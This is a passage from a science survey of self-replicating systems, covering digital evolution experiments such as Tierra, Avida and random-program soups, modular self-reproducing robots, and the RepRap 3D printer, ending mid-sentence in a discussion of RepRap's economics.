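The memory holds 60,000 instructions. A queue gives each program a short slice of processor time in turn. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs, oldest first, though programs that cause errors move up its list and are removed sooner. The system also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and, less often, flips bits throughout memory. Ray set no further goal for the programs. A program leaves more descendants if it copies itself faster or lasts longer.

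Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. One kind could arise from a single flipped bit that changed the pattern marking the start of the copying routine into the one marking the program's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without a copying routine. These could still multiply, because Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other but lets them execute each other's code. When a parasite searched for the missing routine, it found and used a neighbour's. If the parasites became too common, many had no host within range, and their numbers fell until the hosts recovered.

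Some hosts became resistant to parasites, and some parasites overcame the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" then appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the code reset the parasite's processor to copy the hyper-parasite from then on, which drove the parasites to extinction. Later programs of 61 instructions could reproduce only next to similar programs, and 27-instruction "cheats" settled between them and captured their processors.

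Tierra also let Ray run the same community twice with only one species changed, which ecologists can rarely do. He started a community with 20 sizes of host program, switched off mutation, and found eight sizes left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. Parasites may therefore help keep a community diverse, though this was a single comparison.

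### Rewarding programs for solving problems

Programs in Tierra have little to adapt to except each other and the time it takes to copy themselves. Avida, a later system that researchers still use, also starts with a hand-written ancestor, but its programs occupy a grid, one to a square, and get extra processor time for performing calculations. The extra time lets them copy themselves sooner.

The biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues described the best-known Avida experiment in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). They wanted to know whether evolution could produce a complex ability through small random changes. Each population held up to 3,600 programs, descended from one that could copy itself but could not perform any logical operations. Programs could receive processor time for performing nine such operations, with more for harder ones. The hardest, "equals", compares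 two numbers bit by bit and marks where they agree. The language had only one basic logic instruction, so a program had to combine several uses of it to perform "equals".

"Equals" evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 others where it was the only operation rewarded. Rewarding the simpler operations evidently helped because programs that acquired them spread, and later mutations could build on them. This is strong evidence about how complex abilities can evolve, and obtaining it required rerunning evolution many times with one condition changed. But people chose the nine operations and their rewards, so the experiment does not show where new problems would come from once the programs had solved those.

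### Replicators that nobody wrote

Stahl, Ray and the designers of Avida all supplied the first replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Google researchers, tested whether one would appear in a collection of random programs. The main experiment used about 131,000 programs of 64 bytes each, written in a variant of a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions. These move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and form loops.

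In each round, or epoch, the computer picks pairs of programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the result as a single program. It then cuts the pair apart and puts both halves back. Instructions and data share the same memory, so running a pair can change either half. No program earns a reward for anything. A replicator is a program that, when it runs as the first half, writes itself over the second:

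S + F → S + S,

where F can be almost any program. In one example that emerged, two pointers moved in opposite directions, so the program copied itself backwards. The copy still worked because the program was a palindrome.

Checking every program for this ability seemed impractical, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked for signs that one had taken over. They measured

H − K/n,

where H is the average information per byte according to how often each byte value occurs, K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole collection, and n is its length in bytes. Since nobody can compute K exactly, they used the size of a compressed file instead. The measure is close to zero for random bytes, which do not compress well, and rises sharply when the collection fills with copies of one program.

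In 40% of 1,000 runs by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replicators took over within 16,000 epochs. To test whether chance had put replicators in the starting mix, they ran 1,000 new collections of programs for only 128 epochs, and replicators took over in three. When they planted a working replicator at the start, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. The three takeovers therefore suggest that about 14 of the 1,000 new collections had a replicator at or near the start, far too few to explain the 40%. Random mutation was not necessary, since takeovers were about as common without it. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

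Whether replicators emerged depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. Replicators also emerged in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor, but not in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. A hand-written SUBLEQ replicator spreads readily once added, but the shortest that the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. Even in a modified version of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator, none emerged. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, unlike in the automaton that Cotler and colleagues designed, but they seem to be too rare for a random search to find.

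In July 2026, a team that included two of the original researchers challenged the explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a test for individual replicators, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. They run a candidate next to random bytes, run the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continue for five generations. If enough of the program survives, it counts as a replicator. This allowed them to compare interacting programs with programs made entirely at random:

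| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, every value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction did better than completely random bytes, but a well-chosen random mixture was up to fifty times faster. The comparison somewhat favours random search, since the best mixtures use knowledge of the language. The value 64, for example, helps because it is the distance between matching positions in the two programs. When Knierim and colleagues changed only one byte in 200 at each step, the best mixture still beat interaction, but the search took 950 million programs when every byte value was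 equally likely.

They also blocked interactions that combined previously copied pieces of code beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, but they could no longer take over. So interaction seems to be necessary for a replicator to spread but not for the first one to appear. The 2024 measure could not separate these two events. The criticism does not affect the main finding of *Computational Life*, that replicators can arise without a designer or a goal, but it overturns the paper's suggestion that interaction is an especially good way of finding them. Knierim and colleagues now doubt that interaction is a useful model of how organisms recombine genes.

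### Whether the evolution keeps going

Barricelli and the Google researchers wanted to understand how life began. Their programs show that selection can start without a designer, but they rely on a processor, memory and a copying instruction, none of which existed in early chemistry. Ray and the users of Avida wanted to study evolution in experiments they could repeat, so it matters less for their work whether the first replicator is realistic.

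The third reason is artificial intelligence. Natural selection produced human intelligence without aiming at it, so a system that kept producing new adaptations might produce intelligence too. According to *More Recent Developments*, some researchers see such open-ended evolution as a promising route to highly capable AI, possibly beyond the human level. This is close to von Neumann's original hope. Taylor and Dorin add that such programs might develop goals of their own, which is a reason for caution as well as interest.

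The main objection to these programs is that their evolution stops. Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2020 that no artificial system had come close to the continuing inventiveness of living things, and that such systems tend to settle down after an initial burst. Ray described Tierra as open-ended, but mainly in the sense that it produced things he had not planned. The parasites meet that standard, but they do not show that new adaptations would keep appearing.

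One possible reply is that the runs were too short. In Ray's longest runs, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions of computing time. Programs 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within another one or two million instructions of computing time. Someone who had stopped watching before then would have concluded that evolution was over. But the longer programs also went through long periods of little change, and their greater length doesn't show that they had new abilities.

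Longer programs also have more copying errors. At Tierra's usual rates, an 80-instruction program averages 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy, and an 800-instruction program averages 0.3 to 0.8. Two of Ray's communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. He suspected that hardly any of the longer programs could still copy themselves accurately. A fixed error rate therefore limits how complex programs can become, unless they evolve a way to tolerate or correct the errors.

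Another reply is that the programs run out of things to do, and that a more varied world would keep them evolving. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this. The experiment started with about 524,000 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 separate grids. Each grid had its own problem, to calculate the value of a particular polynomial. A program that failed had a 30% chance of being chosen to interact with another program. One that gave correct answers for three inputs was certain to be chosen, unless the experimenters also penalised it for the processor steps it used. Unlike Avida, the system had no built-in way for programs to reproduce, so a program that solved its problem but could not copy itself gained nothing lasting from the extra interactions.

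The abilities to self-copy and to solve problems both evolved from random bytes within a million epochs. The first replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying code, so the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later ones used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which took only a few bytes and left room for calculation. The pressure to solve problems changed how the programs reproduced. Block-copying programs replaced the earlier kind even when there were no problems to solve, but more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instructions, programs with a more complicated copying loop consistently took over if there were problems to solve, but did not do so within ten million epochs if there were none.

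Populations working on a single hard polynomial in isolation consistently got stuck, even with rewards for partial progress. They reliably solved hard polynomials only when the grids were connected, with 5% of interactions drawing a partner from the whole population. A solution to an easy problem could then spread to a grid with a harder one and serve as a starting point there. Barricelli had used much the same remedy in the 1950s when he varied the rules and exchanged segments between rows.

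However, the 32 polynomials are a fixed list, and a population that had solved them all could benefit further only by calculating faster. The media theorist Alexander Galloway similarly argued in 2012 that the predefined game in Barricelli's Tac Tix experiments restricted what could evolve, since the game did not evolve along with the players. Barricelli seems to have recognised the problem. In his last paper on the subject, in 1987, he suggested letting the groups evolve structures, such as membranes, that could change their surroundings. New problems would then come from what other organisms had built. Parasites in Tierra already create problems of this kind for their hosts, but nobody has shown that such a process can continue indefinitely.

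## Robots that assemble copies from ready-made parts

In the late 1950s, Lionel Penrose and Homer Jacobson built physical objects that copied themselves, Penrose from wooden blocks and Jacobson from model trains. Like Barricelli, they were interested in how life began, and they designed their basic units so that a short chain would cause another chain to form. Roboticists took up the idea again around 2000, using units that contained motors and microprocessors.

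People supply every component of these machines, and the machines only join them together, so their production closure is zero. The experiments test how much of the assembly a machine can do without help, and whether its copies can do it too.

### Blocks and toy trains

Penrose was looking for forms of self-reproduction simple enough for the earliest living things to have used. He wanted as few kinds of block as possible, each as simple as possible, that could still form at least two different self-reproducing structures. He also required that no structure form without an earlier one to copy, because biologists do not observe spontaneous generation.

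His simplest set, with its A-B and B-A pairs, meets these requirements. *From Idea to Reality* lists the principles he drew from it, which mostly concern energy. A loose block rests in a neutral state, where its potential energy is lowest. Shaking supplies kinetic energy, and blocks that link store some of it as potential energy. Blocks must also be able to pass on their state by contact, as a linked pair does when it tips its neighbours into the position where they can link.

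Someone has to shake the blocks, but nobody steers them. The blocks cannot pass each other in the channel, so the seed can touch only its immediate neighbours, and pairs further along are presumably copies of copies. In a review of self-assembling systems, Gross and Dorigo (2007) class the blocks as "1-bit replication", since a pair passes on only the choice between A-B and B-A.

Penrose's later models imitated the copying of DNA. Their hooks, guides and release mechanisms allowed chains of any length to reproduce. He argued that such chains could mutate, recombine and undergo natural selection, but the models he built were standard-replicators.

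Jacobson's parts could do much more. Two kinds of self-propelled car ran around an oval model railway with sidings. The A cars carried the assembly instructions in machinery based on the punch card. The B cars could detect a passing car, identify its kind and switch the points. Jacobson placed an A car with a B car behind it on one siding as a seed. The two cars signalled to each other and diverted one A car and one B car from the passing traffic to assemble a second train on the next siding.

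Nobody steered the trains either, but the track and points were already in place, and every A car already contained its instructions. In von Neumann's terms, the train had a builder but no copier. Jacobson sketched versions that would copy the punch card, lay their own sidings or produce more than one offspring, but he did not build them.

Jacobson called such models "simple assemblies of complex parts", the reverse of living things. He still concluded from the trains, information theory and thermodynamics that the first living being was probably not very complex. The trains are weak evidence for this, because they are simple only if one ignores what is inside the cars. Penrose's blocks are better evidence, since they contain no motors or sensors, but they don't show that molecules on the early Earth had suitable shapes.

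### Robots that fetch their parts

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins began with a student course. Freitas and Merkle describe how eight groups of students designed remote-controlled robots, mostly from Lego, that could assemble copies of themselves. The rules encouraged the students to use as many supplied subsystems as possible and to make each one as simple as possible. Chirikjian's group then removed the remote control. In *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system* (2003), Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian presented what they believed was the first fully autonomous self-replicating robot.

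The robot has four subsystems: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. People lay out the parts for a copy at known places on a two-by-three-metre surface painted with blue lines. The robot follows a line to the right tread, grips it, and turns until it detects another line. It follows this line to a silver spot, where the new controller has been placed, and pushes the tread into position. It then adds the left tread and the gripper in the same way. Magnets and shaped blocks help the pieces align. Building a copy takes 135 seconds. Twenty seconds after completion, the new robot switches itself on and follows a line to the starting point, ready to build another.

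Freitas and Merkle report that the robot made slight errors in only a few of more than 20 trials, when somebody had placed a subsystem badly. All the copies could also replicate by the same process. A 1980 NASA study had recommended this "fertility test" for demonstrations of replication, and some later, more elaborate robots have not passed it.

The robot works without human control, but it relies on painted lines for much of its steering. Its controller, probably the hardest part to make, is supplied already assembled. Suthakorn and Chirikjian argued that robots for space exploration would have to replicate their control circuits too. Their students built demonstrations that did this by self-inspection, the method von Neumann had decided against. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) then built a robot that assembled a working copy of itself from six subsystems in partly structured surroundings. They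 recommended using many simple parts instead of a few complex modules.

### Tiles that meet at random

A robot that needs its parts in known locations cannot copy itself from a heap of them, but living cells can copy DNA from components that drift around at random. *Machines making other machines* (2005) describes how Saul Griffith and colleagues at MIT set out to build machines that could copy themselves in a similar way. They used electronic tiles that floated on an air table, which shook to move them about. Each tile had latches, sensors for identifying its neighbours, and a program.

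The tiles came in two colours and formed strings of five, such as yellow-green-green-yellow-yellow. An existing string served as a template for a new one. *Self-replicating (macro-)bots* describes two stages. First, two tiles that collide in the right orientation latch together. They then check the connection and separate if it is wrong, so an error delays the copy but does not spoil it.

Nobody steered the tiles, and they could not move themselves. They copied more information than Penrose's simple pairs, because five positions with two possible colours allow 32 different strings. However, each tile already contained the electronics and program that made the copying possible.

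Griffith's MIT thesis, *Growing Machines*, was aimed at manufacturing. He showed how a string of tiles could fold into a shape determined by the order of the tiles, and folded the letters M, I and T in this way. He concluded that four kinds of tile with seven states each would be enough to replicate any three-dimensional structure, by copying a string and then folding it. This conclusion covers only shape, so a string folded into the shape of a pump would not necessarily work as one.

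### The Cornell cubes

A few months before Griffith's tiles appeared in *Nature*, the journal published *Self-Reproducing Machines*, a short paper by Viktor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University. It described a robot made of a stack of identical cubes, or "molecubes", each about 10 centimetres on a side. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal, so a stack can bend over. Electromagnets on the faces let cubes attach and detach. Every cube contains a motor, a microcontroller and the complete program for replication.

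Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes how a stack of four cubes copies itself:

1. The stack bends over and sets its top cube on the table.
2. The remaining three cubes bend to a "feeding station", pick up a new cube and place it on the one they put down.
3. They continue with more new cubes. The parent cannot reach over a robot as tall as itself, so the unfinished copy helps by moving into position and standing itself up.

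The process takes two and a half minutes. A three-cube robot needs just over one minute, according to *New Robot Reproduces on Its Own* (Owen, 2005). The microcontrollers move the cubes without human steering, following a schedule that depends on time and on contact between cubes, according to Assembly Magazine. But the experimenters had to keep refilling the feeding stations, and the cubes drew their power from the table.

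Larger robots were harder to make. The cubes had to move without toppling, and in Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, Lipson mentioned practical difficulties with taller designs. Two years later, *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007) still presented copying over several generations as something the robots would ideally do.

Zykov and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful candidates, to design the robots. It searched for a flat robot whose shape would let it reach loose modules and put them in the right places, and then for a sequence of movements that would build a copy. It found three different flat robots that could replicate completely. The team worked in two dimensions because finding such sequences for three-dimensional robots was still too difficult.

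### Thirteen kinds of part

A molecube is itself a small robot, as is a module in most other modular systems. In *Hierarchical Assembly of a Self-Replicating Spacecraft* (2017), Langford, Ghassaei and colleagues argued that modular robots had had little effect outside the laboratory because every module needed its own power, computing, networking and motor, which made it expensive. They also criticised a machine that Matthew Moses, Chirikjian and others had described in 2014. It used 18 kinds of part and could assemble some of its own subsystems, but the parts included ordinary motors and processors.

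Langford and colleagues, at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, proposed 13 kinds of part that each do only one thing. Six are mechanical, such as rigid bars and hinges. Three make up motors, two conduct or insulate, and two are for electronics, including transistors. Each part is about five millimetres long, weighs about 10 milligrams and slots into its neighbours on a regular grid. They compare the parts to amino acids, a small set of units from which cells build many different proteins.

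The replicator would be an "assembler" that crawls over the grid, grips parts and puts them in place. They estimated that it would need about 2,000 parts:

| Function | How they arrived at the number | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Two sliding stages, each with eight linkages of 50 parts, plus 10% | About 900 |
| Motors | Seven directions of movement, six coil pairs for each, four parts per pair | About 200 |
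| Electronics | Assumed to be as complex as the mechanisms | About 900 |

A satellite the size of three 10-centimetre cubes could carry one finished assembler and 266,000 loose parts, enough to build 133 more. In a related patent application, *Self-Assembling Assemblers* (Langford, Gershenfeld and Ghassaei, 2017), the grid also supplies the machine's power and control signals.

Nobody has built this assembler. Langford and colleagues made an enlarged version of one linkage, with 48 parts, and assembled simple logic circuits, but they only simulated the motors. The transistor parts contained commercial transistors soldered on by hand, and the team left making parts from local materials to other researchers. The figure for electronics, almost half of the total, is little more than a guess.

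The group's later robots use larger and more complex modules again. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022), Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues described robots that could make structures, more robots or larger robots from a common stock of building blocks. The team simulated the replication because the real robots' magnetic joints were too weak for it. Neil Gershenfeld, the centre's director, told MIT News that a fully autonomous system was still years away.

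The joints were strong enough by 2024. In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld showed a robot assembling another from eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. Each module has a commercial servo motor, a microcontroller and a heater that melts solder to join it to the next. The solder takes about six minutes to melt and set at each joint, so a robot's seven joints take at least 42 minutes. People fed in the modules one at a time and wired up the power near the start, while a central computer planned the movements. As at Cornell, the unfinished robot had to help, because the parent could not reach high enough to place the last modules. The two robots then built a small beam together, but the new robot did not build a third.

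The group is still working towards replication. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) presents another robot, the MILAbot, designed so that one MILAbot could eventually assemble others. In the workshop report *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), Gershenfeld listed "self-reproducing robots" among current projects.

### Robotic Budding

Lipson, now at Columbia University, returned to self-reproduction in October 2026 with *Robotic Budding*, which describes robots that collect loose modules and turn them into a second robot. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that xenobots, clusters of frog cells that gather loose cells into copies, already reproduce in a similar way, while electromechanical robots had mostly reproduced in simulation or in specially prepared surroundings.

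All the modules have the same design. Each consists of two triangular frames connected by two motorised joints, so it can lie flat or fold up. It carries its own battery and microcontroller. Each end has five magnets and can attach to either end of another module. Zhang and colleagues used three modules to make a robot they call a "trilobite" and five to make a "seal" with rear flippers.

To copy the seal, an operator steered it towards a loose module with commands to step forward, turn left and turn right. When the magnets came close enough, the module attached. The operator repeated this until the seal had picked up five modules, all lying flat. These then folded into a second seal while still attached to the first. The operator started a programmed sequence in which the two robots moved against each other until the magnets between them separated. The new seal could then move independently,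 and the operator steered it through several turns. The same procedure produced a copy of the trilobite from three loose modules.

Zhang and colleagues write the process as

R(O) + E → R(O ∪ E) → R(O) + R(E),

where O is the set of modules in the parent, E is the set of loose modules, and R means a connected robot made from the modules in brackets. The parent keeps all its original modules and the offspring consists entirely of new ones, which is why they call it budding and not division. The Cornell robot, in contrast, began by giving up one of its own cubes.

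The Columbia robots depend less on their surroundings than the Cornell cubes did, because they carry their own power and can collect modules scattered over the floor. They depend much more on a human operator, who found the modules, chose the route and judged by eye whether each module had attached. Zhang and colleagues report a single successful demonstration for each shape, so the failure rate is unknown. They have not tested whether an offspring can copy itself, although it has the same hardware as its parent. They call the results preliminary, and plan to add autonomous control, run more trials and attempt a second generation.

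The demonstration does show that the joints and magnets can pick up modules, hold them during folding and release the finished robot without pulling either robot apart. The Johns Hopkins robot of 2003 remains ahead on autonomy and repeated copying.

### What the robots are for

Roboticists have mostly given practical reasons for this work. Zykov told *Assembly Magazine* that self-reproduction is "the ultimate form of self-repair". Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues (2007) point out in *Evolved and Designed Self-Reproducing Modular Robotics* that most robots last only because their hardware is durable, whereas organisms made of weaker materials last because they repair and reproduce themselves. According to Weiss in *Science News*, Lipson suggested sending robots to Mars with a supply of spare modules, and mentioned clearing minefields as another use.

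But a robot can replace a broken module without being able to build a whole copy of itself. Lipson's laboratory has shown this with another system, in which robots made of magnetic modules called Truss Links take in modules from their surroundings or from other robots to grow, replace damaged parts and move better (Parolari 2026, *Un robot de Columbia aprendió a “comerse” partes de otros robots*). Self-repair is therefore a good reason to make robots modular, but a weaker reason to make them replicate.

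To illustrate adaptability, Zykov imagined a spacecraft carrying spare molecubes and one or two assembled robots. If something unforeseen went wrong, an onboard evolutionary algorithm would design a suitable robot and the existing ones would build it. This requires robots that can build many different robots, which is closer to von Neumann's universal constructor than to a robot that builds only itself. The three robots that the Cornell algorithm designed built only their own shapes. At Columbia, the same modules made two different robots, but each built only its own kind.

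The MIT group wants robots that can build large structures, especially in space. In *Recursive Robotic Assemblers*, Smith (2023) compares robots that build more robots to the ribosomes in living cells, which make more ribosomes and so speed up the production of proteins. Gershenfeld proposed to the astrophysics workshop that swarms of robots assemble large structures for observing exoplanets and the early universe. The parts could travel packed flat, and robots could repair or rearrange the structure later.

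Here replication itself could be useful, if the job is large enough. Suppose one robot takes a time t to place each block, and building a second robot takes a time B. For a structure of V blocks, one robot needs Vt, while making a helper first takes about B + Vt/2 in total. The helper saves time only if

V > 2B/t.

If placing a block took one minute and building a robot took 42, the structure would need more than 84 blocks for a second robot to save time. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their second robot made little difference to the time needed to build their small beam. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues' planning software is meant to determine when more robots are worth making.

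However, replication would not reduce the weight of the cargo, because all the material for the copies has to come from Earth. The main economic argument for a lunar replicator therefore does not apply. The robots also cannot keep multiplying once the modules run out, so Langford's satellite would stop at 133 new assemblers.

The Cornell team also concluded, more generally, that mechanical self-reproduction is possible and "not unique to biology", though Penrose had arguably shown this already with his blocks.

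### Whether the modules do the hard part

The main objection to these robots is that somebody else has already done the difficult work by making the modules. Von Neumann had warned against parts that are too large for much the same reason. Freitas and Merkle similarly criticise replicators built from many identical modules, because the modules must be fairly complex and most designs cannot make them. Of about ten such proposals from the late 1980s and 1990s, only one included assembling the modules from simpler parts.

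Lipson answered that replication is a matter of degree. With the mathematician Bryant Adams, he proposed a measure that gives a lower value to replicators that are very simple, make imperfect copies or need a lot of outside help. Rabbits replicate well in a forest and very badly in deep space, so any value applies only to a particular environment. On this view, the Cornell robot replicates, but to a much lower degree than an animal. This seems right, but it concedes most of the objection, because the measure gives such robots a low value for the same reason the critics dislike them.

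Zykov and colleagues also argued that self-reproduction may be easier for machines made from many simple, identical units, as organisms are made from 20 kinds of amino acid. Molecubes are identical but not simple, because each one, unlike an amino acid, contains a motor, a computer and the whole replication program.

The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel proposed starting with a replicator made of very few, very capable parts and gradually simplifying them. Once the replicator worked, its designers would double the number of parts, halve the complexity of each and try again. They would continue until the machine could assemble itself from the most primitive parts or until they met an obstacle they could not overcome. Starting from eight modules, eight doublings would give 2,048 parts, about as many as in Langford's assembler.

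The plan makes sense, but progress has been slow. Jacobson's train had two parts in 1958 and the MIT robot had eight modules in 2024, which is two doublings in 66 years. The parts have not become simpler either. An MIT module has a servo, a microcontroller and a heater, so it is hardly simpler than a toy railway car. The Johns Hopkins group did take the kind of step Toth-Fejel recommended when it went from four subsystems to six simpler ones. The machines with much simpler parts, those of Moses and Langford, have not produced complete copies.

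One likely reason is that errors accumulate. If a robot places each part correctly with probability p and cannot correct mistakes, it completes a copy of n parts with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability, a robot with eight parts succeeds 92% of the time, but one with 2,000 parts succeeds about twice in a billion attempts. The larger robot would need an error rate of about one in 2,900 placements to have an even chance of success. Smith and colleagues' robot failed in 7.1% of its steps when it walked back and forth over a row of blocks, mainly because it could not detect that a step had gone wrong.

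Error correction could solve this, as Griffith's tiles suggest. Langford's parts can also be detached, so an assembler could in principle remove a misplaced one. But it would need sensors and circuits to detect the mistake, and these would add to the number of parts it has to assemble.

A robot that could assemble a copy of itself from Langford's 13 kinds of part would still depend on a factory to make them. Simpler parts are easier to manufacture, but at some point a replicator has to turn raw material into parts, which none of these robots is designed to do. Work on workshops and 3D printers meant to make their own parts starts with that problem, and people usually do the assembly.

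## Workshops and 3D printers meant to make their own parts

In *Scientific American* in 1956, Edward Moore proposed solar-powered "artificial living plants" that would extract materials from air, water and soil, refine them, make them into parts and assemble the parts into more plants. People would harvest valuable materials from the plants, and the harvest would grow exponentially.

According to *From Idea to Reality*, Moore wanted to put the first plants in places such as seashores, where sunlight and materials were close at hand. Later ones might go on the ocean surface, in deserts or in Antarctica. He preferred electromechanical parts to biochemical ones because engineers understood them better. He thought the research would take five to ten years and $50–70 million if all went well, or several decades and hundreds of millions if it did not. Moore expected chemical engineering to be the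 hardest part, since von Neumann had already worked out the logic of replication. He was probably right, as nobody has yet built a small machine that can make motors from seawater and sand.

Konrad Zuse started from machine tools. In his 1957 lecture, he asked what was the simplest workshop that could grow into a complete industrial plant, and called it the "technical germ-cell". Engineers would build only this workshop, then supply it with materials and energy as it grew into the factory. Zuse also imagined a germ-cell making a slightly smaller copy of itself, which would make a smaller one still, until the copies were microscopic. He admitted that different physical principles and manufacturing methods would apply at different sizes, and left that problem to future research.

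Zuse later tried to build part of this. *More Recent Developments* describes the SRS72, an automatic assembly machine made from standardised modules. He intended it as the starting point for a self-reproducing system, but abandoned it in 1974 for unknown reasons, apparently before it worked. Even a finished SRS72 would have been closer to the robots that assemble supplied parts than to a germ-cell.

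In 1979 Freeman Dyson asked whether self-replicating machines would override ordinary economics. The question came out of thought experiments in which replicators transformed deserts on Earth and made other planets habitable, and he predicted that it would be "one of the central concerns of human society in the twenty-first century". The usual assumptions of economics would fail only if machines could multiply without needing more of something scarce, such as labour, land or imported parts. Exponential growth alone would not be enough, because money in a savings account also grows exponentially. RepRap, a cheap 3D printer, became the first practical test of whether machines could multiply without a scarce input, and it still needed its owners' time.

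### Bowyer's plan

In *Wealth Without Money*, an essay on the University of Bath's website, the engineer Adrian Bowyer (2004) proposed a 3D printer that could make most of its own parts. He agreed with Marx and Engels that people who own no means of production have to sell their labour, but thought revolution was a disastrous remedy. He argued that if people of modest means could own a machine that made both useful goods and copies of itself, they would acquire the means of production without taking them from anyone. He called this idea "Darwinian Marxism".

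Bowyer illustrated exponential growth with combs. An injection-moulding machine that makes 10,000 combs an hour makes 240,000 a day. If a printer and all its copies each made one comb and one new printer a day, after 18 days there would be 2¹⁸, or 262,144, printers, together making more combs a day than the moulding machine. He also expected the design to improve quickly, because owners would use their old printers to make parts for better ones. In an interview years later, HackSpace magazine's *The future of 3D printing with Dr Adrian Bowyer*, he gave curiosity as a simpler reason for the project. He had been interested in self-replicating machines since childhood, and when his university bought some commercial 3D printers, he wanted to know whether such a machine could copy itself.

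Bowyer never asked for full production closure. His essay allowed the printer's owner to buy screws, brass bushes, grease, electronic chips, a power supply and stepper motors, and to assemble the machine by hand. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), a paper by Bowyer and six collaborators, explains the reasoning. Almost every organism depends on other species, so they saw little point in making a machine on Earth fully independent. Machines make things accurately and tirelessly but handle them clumsily, while people are the reverse. A printer should therefore make a kit of parts for people to assemble. In return, people would get whatever else the printer could make, as a bee gets nectar for pollinating clover.

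People still assemble the copies of self-replicating 3D printers, because a printer that did the job itself would need arms, grippers and sensors, and it would have to make those parts too.

The team gave the design away for a similar reason. Jones and colleagues argued that a plant that charged for its genome would spread less. They released everything needed to build a RepRap under the General Public Licence, a free-software licence that lets anyone copy and sell the machine without paying royalties but requires people who improve it to publish their improvements on similar terms. They intended the design to evolve through people's choices, as dogs evolved from wolves through selective breeding.

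### How much of itself the printer makes

Jones and colleagues chose their printing method by elimination. Cutting metal requires a heavy, rigid machine, which would be hard to copy. They rejected printers that used lasers or inkjet heads because a printer probably could not make either. That left a method in which a motor pushes plastic filament into a heated nozzle, which builds the object one layer at a time. The forces involved are low, so the frame could be threaded steel rods from a hardware shop, held together by printed plastic parts.

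The first model, Darwin, dates from 2007, and a commercial machine printed its plastic parts. In 2008 Darwin printed all the plastic parts for a second machine except one belt tensioner, which the second machine printed for itself in about 20 minutes, finishing on 29 May. The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* credits Vik Olliver, a team member in Auckland, with printing and assembling the parts. The copy worked as well as its parent. Its accuracy did not depend on how precisely its parts were printed, because whoever assembled it could measure its movements with callipers and correct them with adjusting screws. Small errors therefore need not build up over the generations, but the machine also depends on callipers and a person to use them.

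The usual figure for RepRap's production closure is 48%, but this leaves out nuts, bolts and washers, which make up 73% of the parts. With these included, printed parts are only 13% of the total. The table compares Darwin with Mendel, its 2009 successor. The weights and printing times are calculated from the volumes that Jones and colleagues give, assuming solid plastic at 1.25 grams per millilitre.

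| | Darwin | Mendel |
|---|---|---|
| Self-made parts, by count, without fasteners | 48% | 48% |
| Self-made parts, by weight | At most 11% | At most 20% |
| Total weight | 14 kg | 7 kg |
| Cost of materials | €500 | €350 |
| Time to print a set of parts | About 80 hours | About 74 hours |

These percentages are poor measures of the printer's independence. Jones and colleagues point out that gluing the printer together would eliminate most of the fasteners, which would raise the full count from 13% towards 48% without the printer making anything new. Replacing Mendel's ball bearings with plain ones raised its share to 57%. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70% and planned to increase it by printing electric circuits, though not chips. No version of the printer came close to making the vitamin parts, which are the motors and chips.

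### Why owners stopped copying their printers

At the start of 2008 there were four RepRaps. Two and a half years later, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500, based partly on sales of electronics kits. By that estimate, the number had doubled about ten times, or once every three months, which easily passes Moore's test of compound interest. The first person to sell a complete set of RepRap-printed parts received a case of beer, which the team likened to nectar.

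But the figure of 4,500 includes an unknown number of "RepStraps", machines that could print parts for a RepRap but had mostly laser-cut or hand-made frames. Companies such as MakerBot were already selling RepStraps. A printer could also make a set of parts in little more than three days, so something other than printing speed was keeping the machines that did replicate from doing so much faster.

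Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), an article by a RepRap owner, gives the most convincing explanation. Printers needed a lot of attention, and people had bought them to make other things. They printed objects they wanted, improvements to their own machine or parts for its replacement, but hardly anyone printed copies for others. A set of parts sold for about $120 around 2012, $40 to $60 two years later and $10 to $20 by 2016. The cheapest sets came from countries with lower wages. Bowyer had predicted that prices would fall towards the cost of the plastic, but had not drawn the obvious conclusion. An owner gains from printing a set for sale only if

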